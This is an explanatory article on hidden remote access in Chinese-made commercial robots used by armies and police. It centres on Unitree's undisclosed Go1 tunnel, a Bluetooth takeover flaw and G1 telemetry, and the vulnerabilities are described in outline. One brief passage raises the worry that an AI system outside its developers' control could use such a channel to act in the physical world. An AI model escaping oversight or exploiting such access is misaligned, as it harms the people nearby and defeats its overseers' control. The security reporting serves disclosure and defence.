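# Foreign-made commercial robots in military and police service, and hidden remote access

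## How a maker can keep access to a robot it has sold

Armed forces and police departments buy many of their small robots on the commercial market. Most are drones or quadrupeds (four-legged "robot dogs"), which soldiers and officers use to search buildings, handle suspected bombs and look into places where they would rather not send a person. The largest drone maker, DJI of Shenzhen, and the largest quadruped maker, Unitree Robotics of Hangzhou, are both Chinese. The best-known Western quadruped is Spot, made by Boston Dynamics, an American company controlled by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai.

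A commercial robot is a networked computer, and its maker stays involved after the sale. The maker writes the firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware), issues updates, runs the servers behind the phone app and stocks spare parts. Security researchers have found undisclosed or poorly protected ways to access some of these robots remotely, and the United States has shut many new foreign-made models out of its market. People still dispute what the findings prove about the makers, partly because they use "backdoor" to mean several different things.

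### The parts that matter

*Quadruped State of The Market* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli, 2025) lists the components of two Unitree models, the small Go2 and the larger B2: motors and gearboxes, batteries, foot sensors, cameras, a lidar (which measures distance by laser) and the chips that run them. A drone has similar parts, but with rotors instead of legs and usually a satellite positioning receiver.

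The chips matter most here because they run the software that moves the robot's legs. A walking robot has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), and no person with a joystick can do that. So the operator sends a simple instruction, such as "forward", and the onboard software turns it into leg movements. Anyone who can change that software can change how the robot responds to the instruction.

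Commands reach the robot by one of several routes. In the simplest arrangement that Sabouri describes, the operator's controller or tablet connects directly to the robot over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth and need not involve anyone else. Spot works this way with a tablet, and Unitree supplies both dedicated controllers and phone apps. In a cloud arrangement, the operator opens a web page, possibly in another city, and the video and commands pass through the manufacturer's servers. Sabouri warns assessors that a login check on one layer does not automatically protect the next, so a robot can require a password from the tablet and still accept commands without one by another route.

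The app relies on services that the buyer never sees, which keep the accounts, store the logs and distribute new firmware. Some of these services belong to companies other than the maker. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a growing trade in outside software for quadrupeds, and one firm they name, Formant, provides fleet management and telemetry for both Spot and Unitree robots. Telemetry is data about its state or surroundings that a device sends to its maker or another server. A department may therefore have more than one company connected to its robot.

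### One police robot, from the box to its first update

Suppose a city police department buys a four-legged robot for its bomb squad. This example is imaginary, and real products differ in the details, but nothing in it is unusual.

When a police department buys a robot, the maker or its dealer has an invoice that lists the serial number, the department's name and a delivery address. An officer then installs the app, opens an account and pairs a phone with the robot. The maker's server records the account, the phone and the serial number, then sends back an activation. If the robot needs activation to work, the maker can block its use at this stage by withholding the activation.

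Next the officer connects the robot to the station's Wi-Fi. The robot contacts the maker's server and sends its firmware version, battery condition and fault codes. The server logs the internet address the robot connects from, which gives a rough location. If the telemetry includes satellite positions, the location is exact. From this the maker could work out when the police use the robot and roughly where. The maker could also watch through the camera if the video passes through its servers. A direct radio link can keep the video inside the building, but video sent through the maker's cloud crosses those servers. The maker then has the technical means to view it, unless it is encrypted all the way from robot to officer with keys the maker does not hold.

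A month later a leg joint starts to stick, and a support technician offers to examine it from the factory. The technician would use a remote-access channel, which is any function that lets someone elsewhere connect to, watch or command a device over a network. The officer agrees, and the technician reads the logs, restarts a program and perhaps moves the leg. The technician may well have more control over the robot than the officer does.

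On a well-designed robot, the maker signs each software update with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature before installing anything. This is good practice because it keeps strangers from loading their own software, but it also leaves update control, the power to decide what software a device runs after the sale, entirely with the maker. An update described in its release notes as improving stair climbing could also change what the robot reports, open a new remote-access channel, close an old one or remove a feature. The owner usually has no way to read the file, and inspecting one month's firmware doesn't show what the next month's will do. Such changes are often harmless. In January 2025, for example, DJI turned the mandatory no-fly zones in its American drones into warnings that a pilot can override.

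A department can keep the robot off the internet and load its updates from a memory stick, which stops the reports to the server and the remote sessions. But the maker still chooses what is in each update, and a department that skips updates to avoid that risk also misses the security fixes.

All of this also applies to an office printer, but a robot can move and hit people. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram quadruped moving at 3 meters a second has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to injure someone severely in an uncontrolled collision.

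### Access, update control and supply

The imaginary department depends on the robot's maker in three ways, and fixing one often does nothing for the others. Access concerns who can reach the robot to watch or command it, update control concerns who can change it, and supply concerns who can withhold parts, repairs or online services.

A firewall reduces the maker's access to a robot but not its control over updates, because the department will eventually want new firmware. To reduce that control, the buyer needs the right to inspect the code or install its own, and few commercial products come with either right. The buyer also depends on the supply of parts, since even a robot with flawless security will stop working if its battery wears out and nobody will sell a replacement.

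Governments can also cut supply, as makers can. *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes recent Chinese export controls on drone parts. American import bans further restrict supply to the same departments.

Buyers of robots from other countries can depend on the maker in the same ways as buyers of Chinese ones. Western quadruped makers typically rent out their robots as a service, at around $10,000 a month according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and a department that rents relies more on the maker's continued goodwill than one that owns a Unitree outright. The maker's nationality matters more narrowly, in determining which government can pressure it.

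### Why a connection proves so little

Suppose a technician at the police station records the robot's network traffic and finds that each time the robot starts, it opens an encrypted connection to a server abroad and keeps it open. The technician doesn't yet know what the connection is for.

A connection from a robot to its maker may be ordinary telemetry, a documented support function that stays idle until needed, or a backdoor, which here means a remote-access channel that the maker did not disclose to the owner, whatever its purpose. The three look the same from outside. Office and home routers normally block uninvited incoming connections, so a robot behind one has to open the connection itself, even to let a technician in. Encryption, which should keep outsiders from reading the traffic, also hides its contents from someone checking it at the police station.

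Any of these can have a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the designers did not intend. Even a fully documented support function is dangerous if every unit of a model accepts the same password, because a stranger who learns the password can use it. An undocumented channel can have the same flaw, but the robot's owner does not know there is anything to protect. The remote-access service in Unitree's Go1, which Sabouri calls a potential backdoor, kept a continuous connection to the manufacturer's servers without the operator's knowledge.

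To tell the possibilities apart, an investigator has to look beyond the network traffic to the manual, the firmware and the server at the other end of the connection. Anybody with the robot and enough skill can show that a capability exists. Showing that somebody used it requires records, and the most complete ones are usually the server logs, which the maker holds. A lack of evidence of use is therefore not very reassuring, though it is not evidence of guilt either. The hardest claim to support is that the maker meant the capability for spying or sabotage, which requires internal documents, testimony, or a design with no plausible innocent purpose. An innocent purpose is often plausible, because leftover engineering tools are common.

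A buyer such as a bomb squad can reasonably reject a robot because it has an unexplained remote-access channel, even without proof of intent, just as it would reject a van if someone unknown had a spare key. Accusing the company requires more evidence than deciding not to buy, but people arguing publicly about these machines easily confuse the two.

### Why forces buy them

Price explains much of the appeal. In September 2023, US Marines tested a Unitree Go1 with a rocket launcher on its back. Thubron's *US Marines show off rocket launcher-carrying robot dog in demo video* lists Amazon prices of $2,700 for the cheapest Go1, $3,500 for a better one and about $5,000 for the type the Marines tested. Spot went on sale in 2020 at $74,500. *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that Unitree's next small model, the Go2, released in 2023, cost $1,600.

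The Go2 is a light robot for teaching, research and entertainment, while Spot does industrial inspection, and Chinese robots for heavy work also cost far more than the Go2. In *中国四足机器人，再现无人机的全球统治力*, an article on China's position in the quadruped market, Peng (2026) puts Unitree's education and entertainment models in the tens of thousands of yuan and an industrial model from a smaller Chinese firm at about 300,000 yuan (a little over $40,000). That is closer to Western prices but still below them. Unitree doesn't seem to be selling at a loss to win customers. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute its advantage to cheap, high-volume manufacturing and judge its margins to be much higher than most people believe. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, drawing on the company's prospectus, shows the volume growing from 2,403 quadrupeds in 2022, at an average of 38,600 yuan each, to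 17,946 in the first nine months of 2025.

At the other end of the scale, Seattle's police used a federal grant to buy one Spot for $360,000, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). The city council approved the purchase in April 2026 after a review of privacy and security risks. The robot has an arm, a 360-degree camera and a microphone. It can climb stairs, a big advantage over the squad's five tracked robots, and it can open a door and lift a suspected bomb into a container while its operator stands nearly a mile away. The US immigration agency ICE gave "officer safety" as its reason for wanting Spots, according to Cox (2026) in *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots*. Every force wants to keep people out of danger, but few have a $360,000 grant. Similarly, Diaz (2026), in *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving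 police departments in the lurch*, describes cash-strapped police forces that rely on Chinese drones because they are good as well as cheap.

The published figures for the makers' market shares measure different things. Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* (2026) gives Counterpoint Research's estimates for quadrupeds. Makers shipped about 35,000 units in the first half of 2026. Unitree had 37 percent of them, ahead of three other Chinese firms, AgiQuad with 16 percent, Genisom AI with 13 and Deep Robotics with 10. Among robots for industrial use, Unitree came fourth, with 18 percent. Knuhtsen and colleagues had put Unitree's share of 2023 sales at about 70 percent, so its lead has probably shrunk, mostly to the benefit of other Chinese makers, although the two estimates come from different firms. Chinese makers together hold close to 90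 percent of the world market, according to the Counterpoint figures in Peng.

DJI's position in drones is stronger. The trade site DroneXL (2026) reports research for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which DJI made 96 percent of the drones that sensors detected in the United States, and the American maker Skydio made 1 percent. Most of those drones were hobby models, which Skydio does not make, so the count is a poor guide to police fleets. Worldwide, The Drone Girl (2025) estimates DJI's share of the civilian market at 70 to 80 percent, while CSET cites reports of around 90 percent for small commercial drones. By any of these figures, DJI's update service reaches most civilian drones in use.

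### China's National Intelligence Law

Much of the worry about Chinese makers rests on the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which took effect on June 28 of that year. Under Article 7, every organization and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and must keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require organizations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to an English summary by the legal site China Justice Observer. Under Article 10, the agencies may work abroad as well as at home. Article 17 allows their officers to requisition a company's communications equipment and premises and, if necessary, set up their own equipment there. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen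 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an early and influential reading, objected to the law's "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations. Tanner contrasted the law, which obliges companies to help with intelligence work in general, with an older counterespionage statute that had obliged them to help stop foreign spies. Applied to robots, the argument is that DJI and Unitree are organizations under Article 7 and control updates to machines in foreign police stations, so an agency could order either company to use that control. The company would have no evident right to refuse, and the duty of secrecy would keep the customer from finding out.

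The argument is coherent, but it concerns a power to compel companies and is not evidence that anyone has used that power on a robot. The law does not mention firmware, backdoors or customers' devices, and its phrase "in accordance with the law" could be read narrowly or broadly. It also contains safeguards: Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organizations, Article 19 forbids agencies to exceed their powers, and Article 27 gives everyone a right to report abuses. Chinese officials point to Article 8 when foreign governments quote Article 7. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that faced this argument first, maintained in 2018 and 2019 that no Chinese law authorizes the state to order a backdoor into its equipment. DJI gives a more practical answer, that customers decide whether to share their flight logs, photos and video, and that the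 company cannot hand over what it never received. This is a fair reply about data, but it does not address control over updates, since an order to alter the next firmware would not require any stored data. A company that wanted to use the safeguards to resist an order would have to complain to authorities of the same state, and the law gives courts no role in approving the order beforehand.

Other states also compel companies to help. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) describes China's law as partly an effort to catch up with structures other countries built decades ago, and the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also finds that it codifies existing practice. In the United States, a judge who approves surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can order a company to give technical help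 and keep it secret. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers, with a judicial commissioner's approval, require telecoms operators to maintain the means to assist and to keep the requirement secret. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 applies directly to equipment makers, but forbids any demand that they build in a systemic weakness.

The United States, Britain and Australia, like China, can secretly require companies to assist the state. The American and British powers need a judge's approval, Australian law sets a written limit on what the state may demand, and companies in all three countries can and do fight such orders publicly or before a tribunal. The text of the Chinese law has no equivalent checks, which is a good reason for a foreign army or police force to treat China's powers differently from the other three countries'. It is a weaker reason to trust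 a robot based on its country of origin. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, or NCSC (2023), warned that China's security laws may also compel Chinese nationals who work in China for American firms.

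## The Unitree Go1 and its undisclosed remote-access service

On September 9, 2023, at the Marine Corps training base in Twentynine Palms, California, Marines and Office of Naval Research scientists strapped a rocket launcher to a four-legged robot they called a goat and fired a rocket into the desert. The robot appeared to be a Unitree Go1, which The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* identified from pictures. Marine Corps Times' *Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon* (2023) reports that a Marine spokesman, Captain Johnathon Huizar, then confirmed that Unitree had made it.

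The test was more limited than the pictures suggest. The launcher was a training version, which fires a 21-millimeter practice rocket instead of the 66-millimeter antitank round. The robot stayed in place between two piles of sandbags, with a steel bar bracing its back. Huizar said the Marines were trying out a remote trigger and used the robot only as something to fire from. The officer in charge of the unit's new technology said the appeal was that a Marine could work the safeties from behind cover while the weapon moved closer to its target.

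VICE's *U.S. Marines Strapped a Rocket Launcher to a Robot Dog* quotes a Marine from ONR, who says in a Marine Corps video of the test that the robot did not meet military specifications and was "not what we would issue to Marines". ONR was using it as a test platform, which is a sensible use for a robot costing a few thousand dollars. But a robot on trial still has cameras and can still be connected to a network, and the Go1 came with a remote-access service that its documentation did not mention. The first public hint of this service came twelve weeks after the Marines fired their rocket.

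### What Makris and Finisterre found

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre are security researchers who had already exposed flaws in DJI's drones. They came across the service while tinkering with their own Go1s, and in March 2025 they published a report on it called *Unitree Go1: Who is speaking to my dog?*

Part of the Go1's control software runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer. Makris and Finisterre found a program on it that started whenever the robot did and connected to a Chinese service called CloudSail once the robot had internet access. CloudSail is an ordinary commercial product that engineers use to reach equipment that is hard to access remotely, such as a controller behind a factory firewall. It sets up a tunnel, a private connection over the public internet that joins two machines as if they were on the same local network. The robot opens the tunnel itself,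 so the owner's router lets it through.

The Go1's owners did not know about the tunnel. AHA!'s formal disclosure, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), records that the documentation supplied with the robot did not mention it and that Unitree gave owners no chance to opt in or out. The tunnel was a backdoor, regardless of its purpose, because owners were neither told about it nor given a choice.

CloudSail required an API key to use the tunnels. An API key is a secret code that a program sends to show that it is allowed to use a service. One key worked for every Go1 on the network. Makris and Finisterre obtained a valid key, which let them list the robots, see the internet address each had connected from and open a tunnel to any that was online.

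The tunnel gave access to the robot's control page, which showed live video and required no login. An intruder could also make the robot move. Taking full control of the onboard computer required a password, but every Go1 left the factory with the same one. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* warns that changing the password would probably break some of the robot's own scripts, which relied on it.

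AHA! describes the possible consequences for people and property nearby as catastrophic. For an unarmed Go1 this seems too strong. The robot weighs about 12 kilograms, so at 3 meters a second it has some 54 joules of kinetic energy, about a quarter of what Sabouri calculated for a 50-kilogram machine at the same speed. It could knock over a child or trip someone on a staircase. (With a rocket launcher on its back, the word is easier to defend.)

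The Go1's remote access probably posed a greater risk to the owner's network than to the owner's physical safety. An intruder in the robot had the same network access as the robot itself, and a firewall that blocks outsiders does little to stop an attack from a machine already behind it. Without making the robot move, the intruder could use it to look for other computers to attack.

### The robots on the list

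Makris and Finisterre also used the key to get a rough count of the devices on the service. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 had connected at some time, but only two were active when the researchers looked.

The Go1 came out in 2021 and had been off the market for about two years by March 2025, so many of the robots were presumably in storage and the immediate danger was small. Someone with the key in 2022 would have had access to far more of them. Unitree sold 2,403 quadrupeds of all models that year. 1,919 is large by comparison, so a substantial share of all Go1s must have joined the tunnel network at least once.

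Most of the robots had connected from Chinese internet addresses, CyberInsider reports. A significant number had connected from universities and companies outside China, including MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. A few used the satellite internet service Starlink. CyberInsider interprets this as a sign of mobile or remote use, though people also use Starlink at home.

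None of the networks named in these accounts belongs to a police force or an army. *Import AI 408* (Clark, 2025) quotes a passage in which the researchers note that sellers market such robots for police search and rescue and for military use in active war, and call a live tunnel to the manufacturer in such places "concerning". The worry is reasonable, but it does not show that any of the 1,919 was in such a place.

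### From a suspicion to a CVE

Finisterre had given Unitree a kind of informal notice on December 2, 2023, when he posted on Twitter that the Go1 seemed to contain a backdoor, which he had not yet confirmed. Nothing visible happened for more than fifteen months. On Friday, March 21, 2025, the two researchers published their findings on Twitter, GitHub and LinkedIn, and they emailed the company the next day. AHA! says Unitree cancelled the key that Sunday without announcing it. Unitree gives the date as Monday, March 24, and the time difference between China and the United States may explain the discrepancy.

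heise online complains that Unitree reacted very late. The company has a partial excuse, because a tweet about an unconfirmed suspicion is easy to miss or dismiss. It also had no private warning of the full findings, since the email arrived a day after everyone else could read them. Researchers normally give a maker weeks or months to fix a flaw before they publish. Makris later explained to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that the pair had had "some bad experiences" communicating with Unitree, and gave the Go1 as an example. Still, the company did not need a researcher to confirm that the program existed. It had installed the program itself, and once the matter became public it needed only two or three days to cancel the key.

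On March 26 the researchers asked AHA! (Austin Hackers Anonymous) for help with a formal disclosure. The Texas group can assign numbers in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws. At its meeting the next day, a member demonstrated the takeover on the pair's behalf, and the group published the flaw as CVE-2025-2894, filed under "hidden functionality". Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* presents the listing as confirmation of the finding. The listing is fairly weak confirmation because AHA! was passing on the finders' own report, though its members did watch the attack work.

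Cancelling the key protected every Go1 at once without owners having to install anything, but it left the tunnel program on the robots. AHA! advised owners to switch the program off because Unitree could make the robots vulnerable again by issuing a new key. On March 29, Unitree also shut down the tunnel service.

### Unitree's explanation

Unitree replied on April 1 with a statement that TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* reproduces in full. The company accepted most of the technical findings. It agreed that a person with the management key could control a customer's Go1, watch its video and change its programs, and that this had compromised customers' privacy and security. But it rejected the word "backdoor", arguing that a backdoor involves concealment and intent, while the Go1 merely had a vulnerability.

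Unitree argued that the tunnel program was not concealed, because any owner could log in to the robot's computer with the default password and see it among the other files. This is true and counts in the company's favor, since somebody planning to spy on customers would probably have hidden the program better. But customers do not learn about a product by reading its file directories, and the people who found the program were specialists taking the firmware apart. Unitree's defense also relies on every robot having the same widely known password, which AHA! considers arguably a backdoor itself.

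The company said that the service existed only to demonstrate remote control to customers, and it pointed to a service agreement on its remote-access website that warned of risks to stability and security. But customers with no interest in remote control had no reason to visit that site, and their robots joined the network anyway.

Unitree added that the Go1 is offline by default, so only robots that customers had put online were ever exposed, and that very few were. The researchers' count of two active robots supports the claim that the number was small. Being offline by default offered little protection, however, because owners who connected a Go1 to the internet, perhaps to download something, did not know that this would also open a tunnel. Owners of 1,919 devices connected them at some point.

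Unitree also blamed the leaked key on its supplier, Zhexi, the firm behind CloudSail, which now belongs to another Chinese company, Shanghai Beirui. Unitree said that Zhexi had provided and stored the key, that hackers had obtained it illegally, and that the leak had nothing to do with Unitree's own security. Zhexi may have lost the key, but Unitree chose the service, put the program on its robots and kept the arrangement running for almost three and a half years from October 19, 2021. Unitree also changed the key when it wanted to. Keeping the key secret would have protected owners from strangers, but it would not have restricted Unitree or Zhexi.

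The researchers could not determine why the tunnel was there. They found traces of an older, inactive tunnel program and an unfinished payment page. They asked whether Unitree had planned to sell remote control to the public but never finished the service, or had meant it only for China, in which case it would be odd that robots all over the world enrolled. They also wondered whether the payment page was an excuse prepared in case anyone noticed the tunnel. Makris told Axios that he could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or this was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

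Somebody at Unitree certainly chose to build the program into the robot's startup, which CyberInsider takes as a sign of deliberate design. But an engineer working on a remote-control feature would have made the same choice as a spy. A half-built commercial service that nobody removed seems to fit the evidence best, since it explains the payment page, the older program and the files left in plain view. The evidence can't settle the question, though, because an abandoned feature would also make excellent cover for spying.

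John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House committee on China, told Axios that the flaw was "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security", and a congressional letter followed in May. The finding supports calling the flaw dangerous, at least for the years when many Go1s were online. But Moolenaar had no better evidence of intent than Makris, who had taken the robot apart and would not call the flaw intentional.

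Unitree also said in its statement that its later robots had never used CloudSail and had a "more secure upgraded version" instead. However, Makris and Finisterre published a serious wireless flaw in several of those robots that September, and NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes poorly protected firmware updates across the range. Unitree also said the servers that now send updates to robots overseas are outside mainland China. This may reassure customers worried about where data goes, but Unitree still decides what those servers send.

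### The severity score

MITRE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the official catalogue record, gives the flaw a "medium" score of 6.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for rating the severity of security flaws. Axios called the flaw critical, a label that starts at 9.0. The AHA! page lists the same inputs as MITRE's record but gives a score of 6.1, so one of the two scores must be wrong. Recalculating the score from those inputs shows which one is right, and also how much the score depends on the assumed attacker.

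The formula in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* has one part for impact (the damage a successful attack does) and one for exploitability (how easy the attack is). For a flaw like this one, where the damage formally stays within the system under attack, the score is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth.

The impact part of the score combines ratings for data confidentiality, data integrity and system availability. An intruder with full control of a Go1 can do the maximum harm on all three, so each is rated "high", which has a value of 0.56.

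Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

The exploitability part multiplies four values: 0.85 for an attack over the internet, 0.85 for needing no action by the victim, 0.44 for high complexity, and 0.27 for requiring high privileges.

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.71

The total is 6.58, which rounds up to 6.6. The 6.1 on the AHA! page is a slip.

The low exploitability figure comes from the last two judgments. The *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* defines an attack as highly complex if it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. High privileges means the attacker must already have something like an administrator's rights. Both judgments are defensible for a stranger, who must first obtain the management key, an administrator's credential, and then wait for a robot to come online.

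The key was no obstacle for Unitree. One crude way to represent an attacker with such unhindered access is to set attack complexity to "low" (0.77) and privileges required to "none" (0.85), leaving all other values unchanged, including the impact score of 5.87.

| Complexity | Privileges needed | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High (as published) | 0.71 | 6.6 |
| Low | High | 1.23 | 7.2 |
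| High | None | 2.22 | 8.1 |
| Low | None | 3.89 | 9.8 |

The tunnel's CVSS score rises from 6.6 (medium) to 9.8 (critical) if the need for a key is not counted as an obstacle. The 9.8 is an illustration, not a corrected score. CVSS rules count a key as a privilege even when the company that issued it holds it, so an analyst should still write 6.6. But the rules treat the need for a key as making an attack harder, which is almost no help to a buyer judging the risk from a maker that already has one. A police department can use the published score if it is worried about opportunistic hackers, but if it is worried about Unitree, or someone in a position to give Unitree orders, it needs to know who holds the keys. CVSS has no input for that, or for physical injury, which a walking robot could cause.

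The equation works as its designers intended. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) compared its scores with the judgments of twelve of the experts who maintain CVSS. The scores differed from a scale fully consistent with those judgments by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The 3.2-point difference between the top and bottom rows of the table comes entirely from the assumption about the attacker.

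### Whether anyone used the tunnel

Makris and Finisterre used the service to test the attack on each other's robots, and SecurityWeek reports that they also reached the control pages and live cameras of active robots through it. Nobody has shown that anyone else used it. In its statement, Unitree described hackers altering data and programs on a user's machine, but it gave no date, place or victim and was probably referring to the two researchers rather than to an attack on a customer.

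The official records contain no other attack. On March 28, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted only a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works. In August 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) still showed the flaw as absent from the government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Such records are decent evidence about criminal break-ins, which victims tend to report, but a robot's owner would probably not have noticed access by Unitree or Zhexi, so the records are poor evidence about that. CloudSail's logs could show who opened tunnels to which robots between 2021 and 2025. If the logs survive, Zhexi's new owner presumably has them.

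There is no public evidence that the Chinese state used the tunnel or asked for it. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought it unclear whether the state was behind the tunnel or whether it was something more mundane, such as a disused control interface for the Chinese market. His own concern was that an AI system outside its developers' control could use a channel like this to act in the physical world. The tunnel checked only the key, so any person or system that had the key could have used it. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) concludes that, whether through a backdoor or a design failure, a robot may be reachable in ways its operators do not expect.

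The Marines' robot could have had a working tunnel in September 2023. CloudSail had been running on Go1s for almost two years by then, and CyberInsider reports that all three versions of the model carried the program. But the tunnel needed an internet connection, which a robot steered by hand around a desert firing range may never have had. No one has reported finding an active tunnel in the Marines' robot.

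If the robot was online that day, a person with the key could have watched the test through its cameras and perhaps made it stand up or turn around with a loaded launcher on its back. Firing the rocket would have been harder because the trigger was a separate device attached to the launcher, and no published description of the test mentions a connection between the trigger and the robot's computer. Marine Corps Times asked ONR at the time about using a Chinese company's robot and got no immediate answer. The robot's logs and the base's network records could show whether the robot ever connected to CloudSail, but ONR has not published the results of any such check.

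## Data transmission and wireless flaws in Unitree's later robots

In its April 2025 statement about the Go1, Unitree assured customers that its newer robots were more secure. On September 19, the security company Alias Robotics reported that one of these newer robots, the humanoid G1, regularly sent data to outside servers without notifying its owner. The next day, Makris and Finisterre, who had exposed the Go1's tunnel, showed that a stranger nearby could take over several of the newer models over Bluetooth.

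The Bluetooth flaw and the G1's data transmissions are different kinds of problem, though some news coverage, including Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*, did not distinguish between them. The flaw was a vulnerability that anyone within radio range could exploit and that new firmware could close. The transmissions were a feature Unitree had built, working as intended, and fixing the Bluetooth flaw would not have stopped them.

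### The Bluetooth flaw

The owner's phone sends a new robot the Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. IEEE Spectrum describes two mistakes in how Unitree's robots handled this step. They identified the owner's phone by a secret that was the same in every robot, so anyone who learned it could pose as an owner. They also failed to check the Wi-Fi details they received, so an attacker could instead send commands, which the robot ran with full administrator rights.

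The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids because they share software. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, all Unitree firmware descends from the code of MIT's Cheetah robot.

To exploit this flaw, an attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, typically some tens of meters, whereas the Go1's tunnel could be reached from anywhere in the world. But an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over, and each of those could do the same. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who seizes a police robot at a hostage scene or a bomb call and walks it back toward others like it. An infection seems likelier to spread in a university laboratory or a dealer's warehouse, since few police forces keep several Unitree robots together.

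The outbreak is a projection. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, and AHA! lists a proof of concept but no attack on a customer. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that a real attacker could plant a program that stole data and secretly blocked firmware updates. The owner might then wrongly believe that the robot had received Unitree's fix.

AHA! scored the flaw at 7.3 out of 10, or "high", which looks too low for two reasons. First, AHA! assumed that the attacker already has some privileges on the robot, a requirement it calls "somewhat misleading" because the shared secret supplies them. The assumption follows CVSS rules, which rate each flaw separately, because the weak login has its own CVE. Second, the score counts no effect on the robot's availability, although the published demonstration interrupts the robot's work by restarting it. Changing both inputs raises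 the score to 8.8 under the formula used earlier for the Go1.

Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2. The researchers tried to warn the force before publishing, but Makris says it ignored them.

### What the G1 sent

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports a small study of a G1 that belonged to Alias Robotics, the company Mayoral-Vilches founded. The work included taking the robot apart, reading its software without running it (static analysis), and observing the software in operation. The main evidence about transmissions is a ten-minute recording from September 9, 2025.

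The G1 encrypts what it sends, but Mayoral-Vilches had administrator access and recorded the messages inside the robot before the software encrypted them. The study therefore shows what the messages contained.

The messages were status reports of about 4.5 kilobytes each. They gave the voltage and temperature of the battery cells, the robot's tilt and heading, the positions and temperatures of its motors, the programs it was running and the load on its computer. The software was set to send a report every 300 seconds. The robot connected within seconds of starting up and reconnected whenever it lost the link. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the owner and no way to opt out.

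The recorded data listed in the paper includes no sound, video or maps. Yet the abstract says the robot transmits audio and visual data, and a later chapter compares using a G1 to installing "a foreign intelligence collection platform". For this, Mayoral-Vilches relies on evidence that the robot could send such data. The robot's internal network carries more than 40 streams of data, including microphone sound, camera video and lidar maps, and its software contains a library for streaming video to the cloud. The chapter describes the streams more carefully than the abstract does, as available for "potential transmission".

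The paper's figures suggest that continuous eavesdropping over these connections is very unlikely. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another, a combined average of under 3,000 bits a second. Even tightly compressed telephone speech usually needs about 8,000 bits a second, and live video needs hundreds of thousands. The paper also gives a transmission rate of 1.03 megabits a second to the busier server, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes, some 400 times the recorded total for that server. That rate may be the speed of a short burst.

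One report every five minutes would make two or three reports in ten minutes, but the 187,378 bytes counted are enough for about forty. The remainder could be other routine traffic, or the counter may have started before the recording did. The extra bytes could also hold up to about three minutes of compressed speech, so the byte count cannot rule out a short audio clip.

If the G1 does send speech to a server, it more likely does so through its voice assistant, which had a separate connection to a third server. Mayoral-Vilches recorded this connection but does not report what passed through it. A voice assistant that relies on an online service has to send at least the words of a question. Further testing could show whether the G1's assistant also sends anything when nobody is talking to it.

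Mayoral-Vilches places the two telemetry servers in China. The settings reproduced in the paper list one server for China and a "global" one as the default, which is closer to Unitree's claim that it serves overseas robots from outside the mainland. The location probably matters less than either side suggests, because Unitree runs the service wherever the servers are.

Status reports can still be sensitive. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University in Prague, points out that months of motor and movement data reveal how an organization uses its robot. For a police force, that could include the dates and lengths of operations. But one heading and one set of joint positions every five minutes would not produce the detailed floor plans that Mayoral-Vilches warns about.

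### Two versions and their readers

Alias Robotics also released a shorter version, which Mayoral-Vilches wrote with Makris and Finisterre. The long version withholds the method the team used to get into the robot, while the short one describes the Bluetooth flaw as a way in. This difference helps explain why readers confused the two findings. The short version's summary also states that the robot sends data from several kinds of sensor every 300 seconds. According to CIIRC, the longer version added the network captures and sample messages. These support a narrower claim than either summary makes.

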